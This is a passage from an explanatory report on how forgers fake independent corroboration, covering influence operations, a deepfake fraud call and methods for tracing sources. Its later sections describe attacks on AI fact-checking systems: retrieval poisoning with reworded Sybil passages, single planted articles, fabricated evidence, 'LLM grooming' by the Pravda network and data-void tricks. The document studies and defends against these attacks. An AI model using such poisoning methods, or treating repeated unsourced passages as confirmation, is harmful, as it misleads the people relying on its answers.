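More generally, if there is a chance c that one operator controls all the sources and would make them agree whether or not the claim is true, their agreement can improve the odds by at most a factor of 1/c. An editor who starts at 20 to 1 against the claim and wants to be 95% sure of it (19 to 1 in favour) needs a factor of 380. If c is above about 1 in 380, no number of agreeing sources will be enough.

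If forgers back only false claims, c is the chance of common control when the claim is false, and the numerator of the formula becomes p^n. For five sources and c at 0.01, the factor is still about 32. This assumption matters more for long lists. The factor is about 1.2 at twenty sources and drops below 1 at twenty-one, so unanimous agreement becomes evidence against the claim. At thirty sources, unanimous agreement cuts the odds that the claim is true to about an eighth of what they were.

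**Honest copying.** Sources can also agree because they all repeat one honest person. Five such sources are together worth a factor of 4, the same as that person alone. That is still better than five sources controlled by a liar, which are worth nothing.

Nobody has good figures for c, the chance of common control, and it varies widely from claim to claim. For most claims it is tiny, because nobody would gain from faking support for them. But it rises when forgery becomes cheap enough to be worth doing. In the earlier restaurant example, language models cut the cost of ten false witnesses with new accounts from about $166 to $33. If that raised c from 0.001 to 0.01, the value of five agreeing sources would fall from 249 to 32, even though the sources would look the same.

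The table also holds c fixed as the number of sources grows. That is reasonable for social media accounts, since a forger who has five can easily get five more. But it understates the value of agreement among sources that are hard to control together, such as a hospital, a health inspector and diners who have never met. If the chance that one operator controls ten such sources is 1 in 10,000, their agreement is worth about 1,070 instead of 12.

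### Seven invented journalists and a real research centre

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes two cases in which hidden operators worked through apparently independent people. OpenAI had banned both groups of operators from ChatGPT.

One group, apparently based in Iran, invented seven journalists. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to prepare pitches to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under the seven names, including republished ones, in roughly a dozen small and midsize outlets. The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026.

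One of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", had a column in a small Florida newspaper. Mina's *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (2026) reports that similar articles appeared under that name on the American site Daily Kos and in the British outlet Middle East Monitor. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), citing NBC News, reports that Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the invented writers. If those four writers agreed on a claim, a reader would still have only one source for it, because the same operator was behind all four.

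The three outlets also don't count as three editorial checks, because the Daily Kos articles ran in its community section, where anyone can post without prior staff review.

Some signs of the deception were available outside OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that X's information about the Hoskins account showed a connection through a "West Asia android app", and that Instagram's information placed the account in Iran. Another of the names, "Michael Harrison", had already come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). Searching for such a common name might not have helped an editor much, but an editor should have questioned a supposedly American freelancer whose account was based in Iran.

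The other group worked from Russia and ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, explains that the operators hired researchers under the false name Mia Clark, paid them and directed their work. The centre published more than 60 articles. Most of its material seems to have been original work by staff who did not know that they were working for Russians. Someone who telephoned a researcher would have reached a real person who believed the centre was genuine. By contrast, the International Burke Institute, which OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) had covered in August, put researchers' names on work they hadn't written.

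The Russian operators also forged "leaked" documents and wrote scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk reports that some of these spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

The operators in the Russian case say that in May 2026 they posed as a regional education authority in Lima and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish outlet also covered it, and a member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

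A careful reporter could have confirmed the event with the school, seen photographs and found coverage in two countries, all of it accurate. But if the operators' account is right, the affair started with one false email, so none of this evidence could show that anyone in Peru had wanted to celebrate Bandera. One telephone call asking the education authority whether it had sent the instruction would have exposed the deception. Asking the supposed issuer of a record whether it is real is called issuer confirmation.

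### What the two cases show about AI

The Russian case is weak evidence that language models have made false corroboration easier. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and people did most of the centre's work. The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI warns against taking their claims of success at face value. OpenAI did find press stories that matched the Peruvian claim, but the match doesn't establish that the operators caused them.

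The Iranian case is stronger because the model helped with the articles and pitches that editors accepted. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago. But OpenAI says both operations closely resembled complex ones from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier. The company can also see only the operators who use its products and get caught.

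In both cases the operators gained most by getting material into outlets that others had built. The Iranian group also produced batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes or replies. OpenAI rates the reach of such campaigns from 1 to 6. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the comments a 2, the Iranian articles a 4 and the Russian operation a 5, the highest rating it has given so far. Of the 30 covert operations OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years, those that placed material in real outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

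This fits what Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told reporters in 2024. He said AI could help operators produce more but did not solve their main problem, which was distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). A forger can still reach a newspaper's readers if an editor accepts a well-written column from a stranger. For someone counting sources, an outlet's standing therefore matters less than whether it checked this particular story.

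A campaign can reach people without influencing them, and DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, considers it an open question whether these campaigns change public opinion. Even if they don't, one false confirmation can be enough to get a story published when an editor is looking for a second source.

Common control can also be impossible to see from outside. In 2025 OpenAI described a Chinese operation that posted short English comments on X and placed long Spanish articles on Latin American news sites. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025), some of the sites connected the articles' named author to a Chinese company. That gave readers a clue about the articles, but they had no such clue linking the articles to the comments. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) quotes Nimmo as saying that the company could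 make that link only because it saw the operators using its model for both. Looking for links between sources and finding none therefore reduces c, but not to zero.

### The same story in different words

Before language models, copied reports were often easy to recognise because they used the same sentences. DC Weekly, the fake American news site discussed earlier, removed that clue by rewriting copied reports with a language model.

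Even so, Wack and colleagues could match many of the site's stories to their sources. The model had changed the wording, but the rewritten versions kept the same facts, people and quotations as the originals. They also appeared on the same day and used the same pictures or videos. Quotations are probably the most durable of these clues, because operators can easily choose another picture or wait a day, but they can't change a real quotation without making the story less accurate.

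AI also gave the operators a wider choice of material to copy. They had mainly used the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT, whose stories already had the slant they wanted. With a model to change the tone, they could also use Fox News and translate Russian state media. The site's average score on the researchers' measure of topic variety rose from 0.29 to 0.45. A site with varied news looks more like an independent newspaper, which is what someone searching for a second source hopes to find.

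Most of this material was ordinary news that DC Weekly used as a backdrop for more than a dozen invented stories, largely about corruption in Ukraine. One claimed that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. DC Weekly and the Russian research centre both published much that was true or honestly researched. Operators like these also back true claims, so their sources can pass many spot checks before publishing a false claim that matters.

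*The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes the well-established finding that people are more likely to believe a claim after seeing it several times. People find it hard to discount this repetition even when they could notice it. When each version is worded differently, readers also lose the most obvious reason to suspect that the versions share a source. Software that counts sources has the same difficulty.

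### A video call with no real colleagues

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, asking for secret payments. The employee suspected fraud, but then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the financial officer and several other colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about $25 million, and discovered the fraud after contacting head office.

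Hong Kong police said that everyone else on the call was fake. By their account, the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from public footage, and it involved almost no real conversation. The fraud relied mainly on fake faces and voices, not written text, but the employee reasoned as people do in other checks, that a group of colleagues was safer to trust than one person who might be an impostor.

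The number of colleagues made no difference, because whoever sent the invitation decided who would appear. Everybody on the call would support the request whether it was genuine or fraudulent, so the factor in the formula is 1 for two colleagues or ten. A call to the financial officer, on a number from the company's own directory, would have been stronger evidence than the entire meeting.

### Tracing reports and choosing sources

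A checker who wants to rely on several sources can do four things before counting them.

1. Trace each report back to whoever first saw or recorded what happened.
2. Find some sources that nobody offered.
3. Ask who could control all the sources that are left.
4. Compare the accounts, looking for shared mistakes as well as disagreements.

The editor with ten posts about food poisoning at a restaurant starts tracing them by asking each person how they know. If six heard about it from a neighbour and the other four say they were ill, the editor has at most four witnesses, plus the neighbour if the neighbour ate there. With news reports, the editor can look for the earliest version and compare quotations, pictures and publication times, as Wack and colleagues did. Reports that can't be traced should count together as one source at most, because nothing shows that they have separate origins.

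A forger's job is much harder when the editor chooses the sources. Suppose 100 people ate at the restaurant that night, and a rival has persuaded ten of them to lie. If ten people come forward, all of them could be liars, but if the editor picks three diners at random, the chance that all three are liars is about 1 in 1,350. Some diners will have stayed well even if the story is true, so the editor will need to speak to more than three.

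Getting a list of diners is difficult. The restaurant has the bookings, but it also has reasons to leave out anyone who complained. The editor can ask the people who were ill who else was in the room, but that lets them choose the next witnesses. The local health department is a better place to start, if the editor finds its number independently. It may have received complaints from people who have never posted anything. It may also refuse to discuss them, which would not confirm the claim.

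To judge whether the sources are under common control, the editor should consider who might gain from the story, such as a rival restaurant, a former employee with a grudge or a customer demanding a refund, and whether any of them could have produced all the evidence. Any of them could certainly have produced ten posts, but probably not ten posts and two diners the editor found independently. The editor should also check whether all the evidence came through a single channel, such as an email thread, a spokesperson or a video link, because whoever runs that channel could control what every source appears to say.

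Small disagreements are useful because honest witnesses notice and remember different things. One diner thinks the fish came at eight, another says nearer nine, and a third can't remember having fish. Under the formula's assumptions, the operator never lets a source dissent, so 16 confirmations out of 20 would be much stronger evidence than 20 out of 20, with a factor of almost 17 million compared with about 2.

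A forger can ask a language model to include four witnesses who doubt the claim and some confusion about the fish. If the forger copied the pattern of honest disagreement perfectly, the factor for those 16 out of 20 would fall from 17 million to 100, the same ceiling of 1/c. Disagreement is therefore only modest evidence of honesty, at least when the witnesses give written accounts. It is stronger evidence when the editor questions them separately, in person, about things they didn't expect to discuss.

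Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct details. If one honest diner in twenty would get the chef's name wrong in a particular way, two independent diners would both make that mistake only once in 400 cases. Scholars use the same reasoning to work out which medieval manuscripts were copied from others. The mistake could still have an innocent shared cause, such as a misprint on the menu, so the editor should check the menu before accusing anyone.

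By the end, the editor may have only one source that isn't traceable to another. One good witness can still justify more reporting, and sometimes a story that openly rests on that person's account. But the editor shouldn't write that ten customers confirmed the claim.

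## Letting an AI system confirm claims from the web

An editor with no time to trace sources can ask a chatbot whether the restaurant made its customers ill. The chatbot searches the web and replies with a short answer and a few links. If the linked pages agree, the answer looks well supported, even if one person wrote all of them.

Chatbots and fact-checking agents that search the web generally work in four steps:

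1. Search: the system turns the question into a query and collects pages that match its words or meaning.
2. Rank: it sorts those pages by relevance and keeps the best few, such as the top ten.
3. Read: it passes their text to a language model.
4. Combine: the model writes one answer, choosing between pages where they conflict.

Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. An agent can repeat the steps, searching again whenever it needs more.

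This process doesn't require the system to find out who controls the pages. A page that a forger wrote to support a claim is highly relevant to questions about that claim, so it can easily rank well. In the last step, six pages that agree can then pass for confirmation, although nobody has checked that six different people wrote them. In their survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) find that research on these weaknesses is growing but still fairly limited.

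### Repetition without a second source

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 openly available models choose between conflicting sources. They showed each model two tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or product, and named an invented source for each table. Most models favoured government bodies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts.

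Repetition reversed that order. When two social media accounts each supplied a copy of the same table, every model favoured their version over the government's, and preferences moved by an average of 34 percentage points. They moved by 30 points when one account supplied both copies, but by only 6 when the researchers showed the table once and named both accounts above it. Almost all of the shift therefore came from repeating the text rather than from adding a second source.

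Telling the models to judge the sources' credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Extra training worked better, and combined with an instruction to consider credibility, it cut the effect of repetition on one small model by almost 80%. The models had to pick an answer without reasoning first, so newer systems that reason before answering may behave differently.

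### Six false passages in different words

A forger doesn't have to repeat the same text, since a language model can reword it for nothing. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, published in July, tested what happens when all the false passages come from one generator but look different. (A Sybil attack defeats a system that counts participants by creating many false ones.)

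For each of 2,982 factual questions, the researchers chose a wrong answer and had a small Llama model write six passages supporting it. A Qwen model checked the passages, and the researchers discarded any set in which three or more supported only the correct answer. On average, two passages in a set shared 32% of their distinct words.

They then tried to detect the false passages in a sample of 500 questions, comparing the reworded sets with sets of near-identical copies.

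| Filter | Sets of copies caught | Reworded sets caught | Genuine pairs on the same topic wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 60% of words shared | 100% | 0% | Not given |
| Similarity of meaning, 0.90 or more | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Similarity of meaning, 0.95 or more | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Similarity of meaning, 0.99 or more | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The word filter is useless against reworded passages. The meaning filter is better, but it also flags genuine ones. Ten genuine passages make 45 pairs, so at these rates the 0.95 setting would wrongly flag about one pair per question, and the 0.90 setting about five. Losing one good passage in ten might be acceptable if it means catching 86% of the false sets. But the forger in this test had to vary only the wording, and one who also varied the details would probably be harder to catch.

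No setting can fully solve the problem, because these filters measure how similar two passages are, not whether they have the same origin. One writer can produce six false reports of a fire that are only as similar to each other as two honest reports, which share the street, the time and the number of people hurt.

Lee and Kim also measured how the false passages affected answers. They gave a Qwen model ten passages per question: the six false ones, two that supported the correct answer and two others.

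| Model's response | With six copies | With six reworded passages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| The forger's answer | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| Some other wrong answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |
| No answer | 38.2% | 30.8% |

Rewording made the forger's answer almost six times as common. The total share of wrong answers rose much less, from 45.4% to 50.0%, so rewording mostly changed which wrong answer the model gave. That still matters a great deal to someone checking a particular claim, because the forger wants the system to confirm that claim rather than just give any wrong answer.

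The copies helped the forger surprisingly little here, given how strongly repetition affected the models in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues. This may be because those models had to choose between two answers, while this one could give any answer or none.

Six false passages out of ten is also an extreme case. In a more realistic test, Lee and Kim added the six to a pool of candidates from Wikipedia and had the system rank them all, and about four of the six reached the top ten. Across five models, the share of answers matching the forger's rose by 13.5 to 20.9 percentage points, and the share of correct answers fell by 8.5 to 15.5 points. Even in this test, the forger did not have to get pages into a search engine's results. The models were also fairly old, and even without false passages the best of them got fewer than half the questions right under the strict scoring.

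### How far one false article can shift an answer

A forger may need only one passage. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four invented webs with 15,476 articles on 77 sites, then asked models questions they couldn't answer from memory. In half the tests, they put one false article at the top of the first search results. With that article present, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%.

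Several articles supported the true answers, while the false answer usually appeared only once, so a system that looked for corroboration could have found the truth. The models could also search almost without limit. But GPT-5 used its search and reading tools an average of 6.61 times per question with the false article present, barely more than the 6.45 times without it. In a small comparison, people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. All the models are now more than a year old, and they had only basic instructions. Products with better instructions might do better, especially if they have to look for a second source before answering.

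In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how fabricated evidence affects language models' belief in false claims. They had GPT-4.1 turn real news articles into 4,800 false claims, write evidence for each and revise that evidence to remove obvious errors. Seven models or model versions then rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

The evidence raised the ratings by an average of 93.0%, and GPT-5's by 119.6%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scale starts at 1, not 0. In points, GPT-5's average rose from about 1.6 to 3.5, or from disbelief to slightly above the middle of the scale. Unrevised evidence had little effect and sometimes lowered the ratings. A single revised item raised GPT-5's ratings by 85.4%.

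The false evidence also changed models' advice. Across 800 questions, such as whether to get vaccinated, it changed 29% of GPT-5's recommendations, often replacing cautious advice with riskier advice. One model gave ratings 23.1% higher when it reasoned before answering, perhaps because reasoning helped it build on the false evidence but gave it no way to check that evidence.

Raising a rating after seeing good evidence can be reasonable, and human experts also found 89.5% of the fabricated items credible. The models' mistake was to treat the evidence as already verified, which is a poor assumption when anyone can write such evidence.

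As a remedy, Wan and colleagues had a model describe the apparent purpose of each piece of evidence, such as quoting selectively to support a claim, and put that description before the evidence as a warning. The warnings lowered the average ratings of false claims by 8.4% to 40.9%, depending on the models. For the subtlest false claims, GPT-5's average rating was 1.94 before it saw any evidence and 3.91 after it saw the evidence without warnings. Warnings from GPT-4.1 reduced the average to 2.81, but warnings from GPT-5 itself reduced it only to 3.37.

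GPT-4.1 had also written the evidence, which may have made it unusually good at spotting the tricks. A more basic problem is that honest evidence is also meant to support a claim. These results cover false claims, and a warning that lowered the ratings of true claims just as much would make the checker more cautious but no better at telling true claims from false ones.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

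The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing their own stories. Some researchers suspect that the network's main purpose is to get this material into chatbots' answers, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

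The AI Incident Database describes a March 2025 report by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network, and the chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their answers.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in a Harvard journal, found far less. On April 22, 2025, its researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions several times each, from Britain and Switzerland. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Most of the answers citing Pravda didn't endorse the claim, though about a third of those that didn't endorse it presented the site as one side of conflicting reports.

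All 34 answers that cited the network answered ten narrow questions, some about details that only Pravda sites had covered. None of the 96 answers to the three questions about widely debunked stories cited it. The researchers therefore blame "data voids", topics on which little reliable material exists. They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing all of them and counting some answers that had flagged a claim as false.

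The study is based on 416 answers to 13 questions, so its results apply much more to those questions than to chatbots in general. NewsGuard's rates are also hard to apply to ordinary users because of its method. In a later audit, NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and in a way meant to get round the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025).

The two explanations are compatible, because an operator can fill a data void deliberately. NewsGuard (2025) itself attributed some of the failures in its June audit to reliable information being scarce or late during breaking news. Whether the network was written for chatbots matters to anyone investigating Russia, but someone checking a claim faces the same danger either way. That danger is greatest when few others have written about the subject.

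Later tests are more reassuring about well-known falsehoods. UTS (2025), an Australian university, published an informal test that November in which ChatGPT and Copilot linked to fact-checks when rejecting two of the claims NewsGuard had used. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots failed less often than search engines in a test with NewsGuard in August. The standard was more lenient for search engines, which failed only if every relevant link on the first page gave false information, whereas a chatbot failed if it left a false claim unchallenged.

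But chatbots still make many mistakes on current news. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January.

### A disease and a contest that never existed

An invented subject is a perfect data void, because its inventor has written everything about it. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and mentioned it in a few blog posts and preprints (papers that no journal has reviewed). The preprints named a university that doesn't exist, thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and stated that the whole study was made up.

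In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says chatbots began to suggest the disease she had invented to people who described its symptoms, though only after more common explanations. A peer-reviewed journal then published a paper that cited the disease as real. The citation looked like independent support but was based on her invention. She says it made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real.

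BBC reporter Thomas Germain got a similar result with one page on a personal website. It ranked technology journalists by their success at eating hot dogs and put Germain first, citing a contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, according to Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Futurism reports that Anthropic's Claude was not fooled and that the others sometimes said it might be a joke. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost nobody had searched for the subject before, so the page had no competition.

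A rival ranking by another journalist did not displace Germain's. Germain thinks this was mainly because a BBC article and several blogs had since repeated the original claim. The BBC article repeated it only to explain that it was false. If Germain is right, even a debunking can make a claim look better supported when a system detects the repetition but misses the denial.

Both cases are anecdotes, and neither gives a failure rate. Companies have more serious reasons to try the same thing. Germain cites research finding that when people ask ChatGPT for the best product of some kind, about 44% of its answers cite a page where a company ranks itself first.

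### Making an automated checker harder to fool

A system can group pages by owner or origin before it compares them. It would then count the 150 Pravda sites as one source at most and trace a copied story back to the outlet that first published it. The experiment by Schuster and colleagues suggests this would help, since claims influenced the models much less when they appeared once than when they were repeated.

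Grouping works only where the system can detect a connection between sites. A forger who registers six sites separately and rewrites every story may leave no visible link. Grouping also discards some real corroboration. Two local papers with the same owner may each have sent a reporter to the fire, and a paper that reprints an agency story may add an interview of its own. A system can avoid some of this loss by grouping individual claims instead of whole sites, but that takes more work.

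Giving more weight to established sources would have helped with the hot dog contest. Models already do this to some extent, but often for a bad reason. The newspapers in the experiment were invented, so the models were favouring names that sounded like newspapers, which anyone can make up. The system needs a list of trusted outlets that doesn't come from the pages it is judging. Even a good list will miss an honest witness with no reputation, and it won't catch a false claim that a respected outlet has accepted, as the journal did with bixonimania.

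A stricter system can require a primary record, such as a court judgment on the court's own site or an inspection report from the health department. The record should come from somebody other than the person making the claim, because otherwise claims about the invented disease would pass, since its preprints were the original source. The hot dog contest claim would fail unless the organiser had published results.

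This rule is probably the hardest to cheat, but it rejects many true claims. Most events leave no public record, and official records often appear weeks later. Like the agent in the VEX-Bench cost comparison, a system limited to the web will often find nothing. It should then report that it found no record, not that the claim is false.

The remaining option is to decline to answer when coverage is thin. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* quotes NewsGuard's finding that chatbots declined 31% of questions about false claims in the news in August 2024 and none a year later. Over the same period, the share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025).

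Correct responses also increased, from 51% to 65%. The cautious chatbots of 2024 were more useful overall if the harm of a false answer is more than about 0.8 times the benefit of a correct one. For an editor about to accuse a restaurant, the harm is clearly much greater than that. The comparison is rough because the chatbots and the claims both changed between the audits.

Forged pages can also make a system think it has enough sources when it has few. In the more realistic test by Lee and Kim, the rate at which models declined to answer fell by 1.9 to 11.5 percentage points across all five models after the false passages were added. A system should therefore group its sources before it decides whether it has enough of them.

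Forgers can also exploit an AI system's caution. To stop a true story, they can plant passages that contradict it and leave the system unable to decide. When Lee and Kim supplied ten passages, six of them false, one Qwen model declined to answer about 31% of the questions it had previously got right.

Germain advises against relying on AI answers for recent news or local businesses such as restaurants, which only a few pages may cover. The editor can still use the chatbot to find the earliest post about the illness and the health department's website.

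## Trusting a track record, a review or an expert's standing

An editor who can't find enough evidence for a claim may still trust the person who makes it. Most people check a stranger more closely than they check a doctor whom newspapers have quoted for years or a shop with 3,000 good reviews.

Trusting a good record used to be sensible because building one took years of real dealings, which few cheats would bother with. The risk of losing it also gave even selfish people a reason to behave well. Language models make a record much easier to build if it consists mostly of writing. How much people fear losing a record depends on how hard it is to start again under another name, and starting again was already easy on the internet.

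### Why newcomers have to pay their dues

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, model a community in which a new name costs nothing. In each round, members meet in random pairs and each either cooperates or cheats. Everyone can see how a name has behaved in the past, but not who is using it. These are the points a member gets from one meeting:

| | The other member cooperates | The other member cheats |
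|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 1 | −1 |
| **You cheat** | 2 | 0 |

If nobody can change names, members can trust newcomers and punish only people who cheated in the previous round. A cheat gets 2 instead of 1, but must then accept being cheated in the next round to regain trust, which means getting −1 instead of 1. Cheating brings no net gain if the cheat has at least an even chance of still being in the community for that next round.

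If people can change names freely, a cheat can take a new one after every round and get 2 each time. The community has to treat newcomers badly to prevent this. Suppose established members cheat each newcomer once, and newcomers accept it. Someone who keeps cheating and changing names now alternates between 2 and −1, for an average of 0.5, while someone who keeps one name and cooperates gets 1.

Honest newcomers suffer because cheats can pose as newcomers. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues", and they prove that no stable arrangement can produce much more cooperation in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes. Some arrangements look better in theory. For instance, members could all agree to cheat forever after the first offence, but then a single mistake would end all cooperation.

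Dues deter cheats only if cheats lose more by starting again than they gain by cheating. In the example, starting again loses them 2 points, because a newcomer gets −1 instead of 1. Suppose a forum instead asks newcomers for fifty helpful answers, and a language model reduces the effort of writing them to the equivalent of 0.2 points. Cheating once gains 1 point, so it is worthwhile again. The forum could ask for more answers, but that would mostly burden newcomers who write their own.

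Friedman and Resnick also consider charging an entry fee, which lets members trust newcomers but keeps out people who would gain little from joining. Banning anonymity would harm people who need it, such as whistleblowers and members of AIDS support groups. Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person one pseudonym per community, with no replacements, which requires an organisation that can tell whether someone already has one.

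### Experts and writers nobody can find

Journalists often find experts through services that pass their questions to people who want to be quoted. One of these services, Qwoted, has banned hundreds of PR agencies, executives and supposed experts, according to *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content* (Waugh, 2026). Some appeared not to exist, while others used AI to write their answers or commented on subjects they knew little about.

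One of the banned experts was James Allen of Billpin, whom CBS News, the *New York Post*, *Business Insider* and others had quoted on personal finance dozens of times. Qwoted flagged the account for repeatedly sending AI-generated answers and failing its identity checks. Allen never answered requests from Press Gazette, the British trade publication that Waugh writes for, to prove that he exists, and Billpin's website is now blank.

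Dr Eleni Nicolaou, supposedly an art therapist from Cyprus, appeared in the media more than 30 times within a few months, including in *Forbes*, *Vice* and *Glamour*. Waugh (2026), in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, found no sign that Nicolaou had a practice. All the online profiles led back to a page on the website of Davincified, which sells paint-by-numbers kits. Press Gazette thinks that AI generated the profile photograph and much of the commentary.

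The usual motive is search ranking. A news article that quotes an expert often links to the expert's company, and links from reputable sites help the company rise in Google's results even if no reader remembers the expert.

Press Gazette has also failed to verify at least eight finance writers, many of whose articles praise new cryptocurrencies. The first four have published more than 1,000 articles between them. Four more appeared in publications including *Forbes*, *Entrepreneur* and *The Next Web*. *Tech websites remove articles after failing to verify journalists exist* (Waugh, 2026) reports that none of the publications Press Gazette asked could verify the writers' credentials, and that two sites removed their articles. *Press Gazette finds four more crypto writers it cannot verify exist* (Rijo, 2026) reports that two agencies named in the reporting deny employing the writers. Some of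 the writers could be real people using pen names, but a reader would still not know who they were or who was paying them.

Each publication that quotes an expert makes it easier for that expert to get into the next. An editor who looks up Nicolaou finds *Forbes* and *Vice*, and may assume that somebody there checked. Suppose an editor who checks an invented expert has a 10% chance of exposing the fake, and real experts always pass. If thirty editors check separately, an invented expert gets past all of them only about 4% of the time, so thirty appearances would raise the odds that the expert is real by a factor of about 24. If only the first editor checks and the other 29 rely on earlier articles, an invented expert gets through 90% of the time and the factor is about 1.1. The search results look the same in both cases, so an editor who calls an earlier publication should ask how it confirmed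 that the expert exists.

This problem predates language models. The second group of finance writers promoted coins including Gladius, which went on sale in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. But models let one person answer far more journalists, and on subjects that person knows nothing about. Dan Simon, Qwoted's chief executive, says AI has made the problem much worse.

A company can also gain a reputation it did not earn by buying publications that readers already trust. Global Investigative Journalism Network's *The Rise of AI-Generated 'News' and Fake Journalists* describes an investigation by the news site Futurism into a company that had acquired dozens of genuine news publications. The company published thousands of articles under more than 50 author names, many with invented qualifications, and later admitted that the bylines "did not identify real people".

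### The Burke Institute's borrowed scholars

Someone can also steal a reputation without generating any text. The International Burke Institute describes itself as an expert community based in Israel, and its website has listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had banned ChatGPT accounts that were promoting the institute and were very probably in Russia.

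OpenAI examined 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Some appeared under the wrong names. For example, the website attributed an article on migration to an Australian professor of food science whose name resembles one of the real authors' names.

According to OpenAI, its models produced none of the articles on the site. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the articles, and told it to remove any signs that the writer was Russian. OpenAI can't rule out that they used other companies' models, but copying an article doesn't require a language model.

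The experts listed on the website included at least three people who work or have worked at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. None of them had heard of the institute, according to Brandt in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. The website also claimed UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied. Meta found that the operators had also tried to place made-up papers by invented authors on sites that host genuine research.

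In a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, the institute "strongly rejects" a report in *Le Monde* that implicitly linked it to foreign information operations. It says it publishes original research and keeps a library of other scholars' work "with full source attribution". A library could explain the copied articles, but not the wrong names on them. Brandt notes that the statement was unsigned and didn't address UNICEF's denial. OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute, but could not determine how they were connected to the Russian operators.

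Few people saw the social media posts, and OpenAI rates the campaign's reach at the low end of 3 out of 6. A journalist or conference organiser could still have taken the list of scholars seriously. An easy test would be to write to three of them at their university addresses. If half the names on a long list were used without permission, there is about an 88% chance that at least one of the three scholars never gave it.

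### Reviews from people who may not be customers

Product reviews are short and informal, and their writers don't need any standing. A shopper relies on the number of reviews and on the assumption that most come from real customers.

Reading reviews closely doesn't help much in spotting fakes. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, asked people to tell real product reviews from ones written by language models. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. They were too suspicious of praise and too ready to believe fake complaints. Language models did no better, partly because they tended to accept reviews as real.

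Nobody knows how many reviews are fake. Meng and colleagues cite a 2023 British government study that estimated that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping sites were probably fake, most of them positive. That figure includes reviews that businesses paid people to write. Trustpilot, a large site for reviews of businesses, removes about 6% of reviews as fake, but it can't count the ones it misses.

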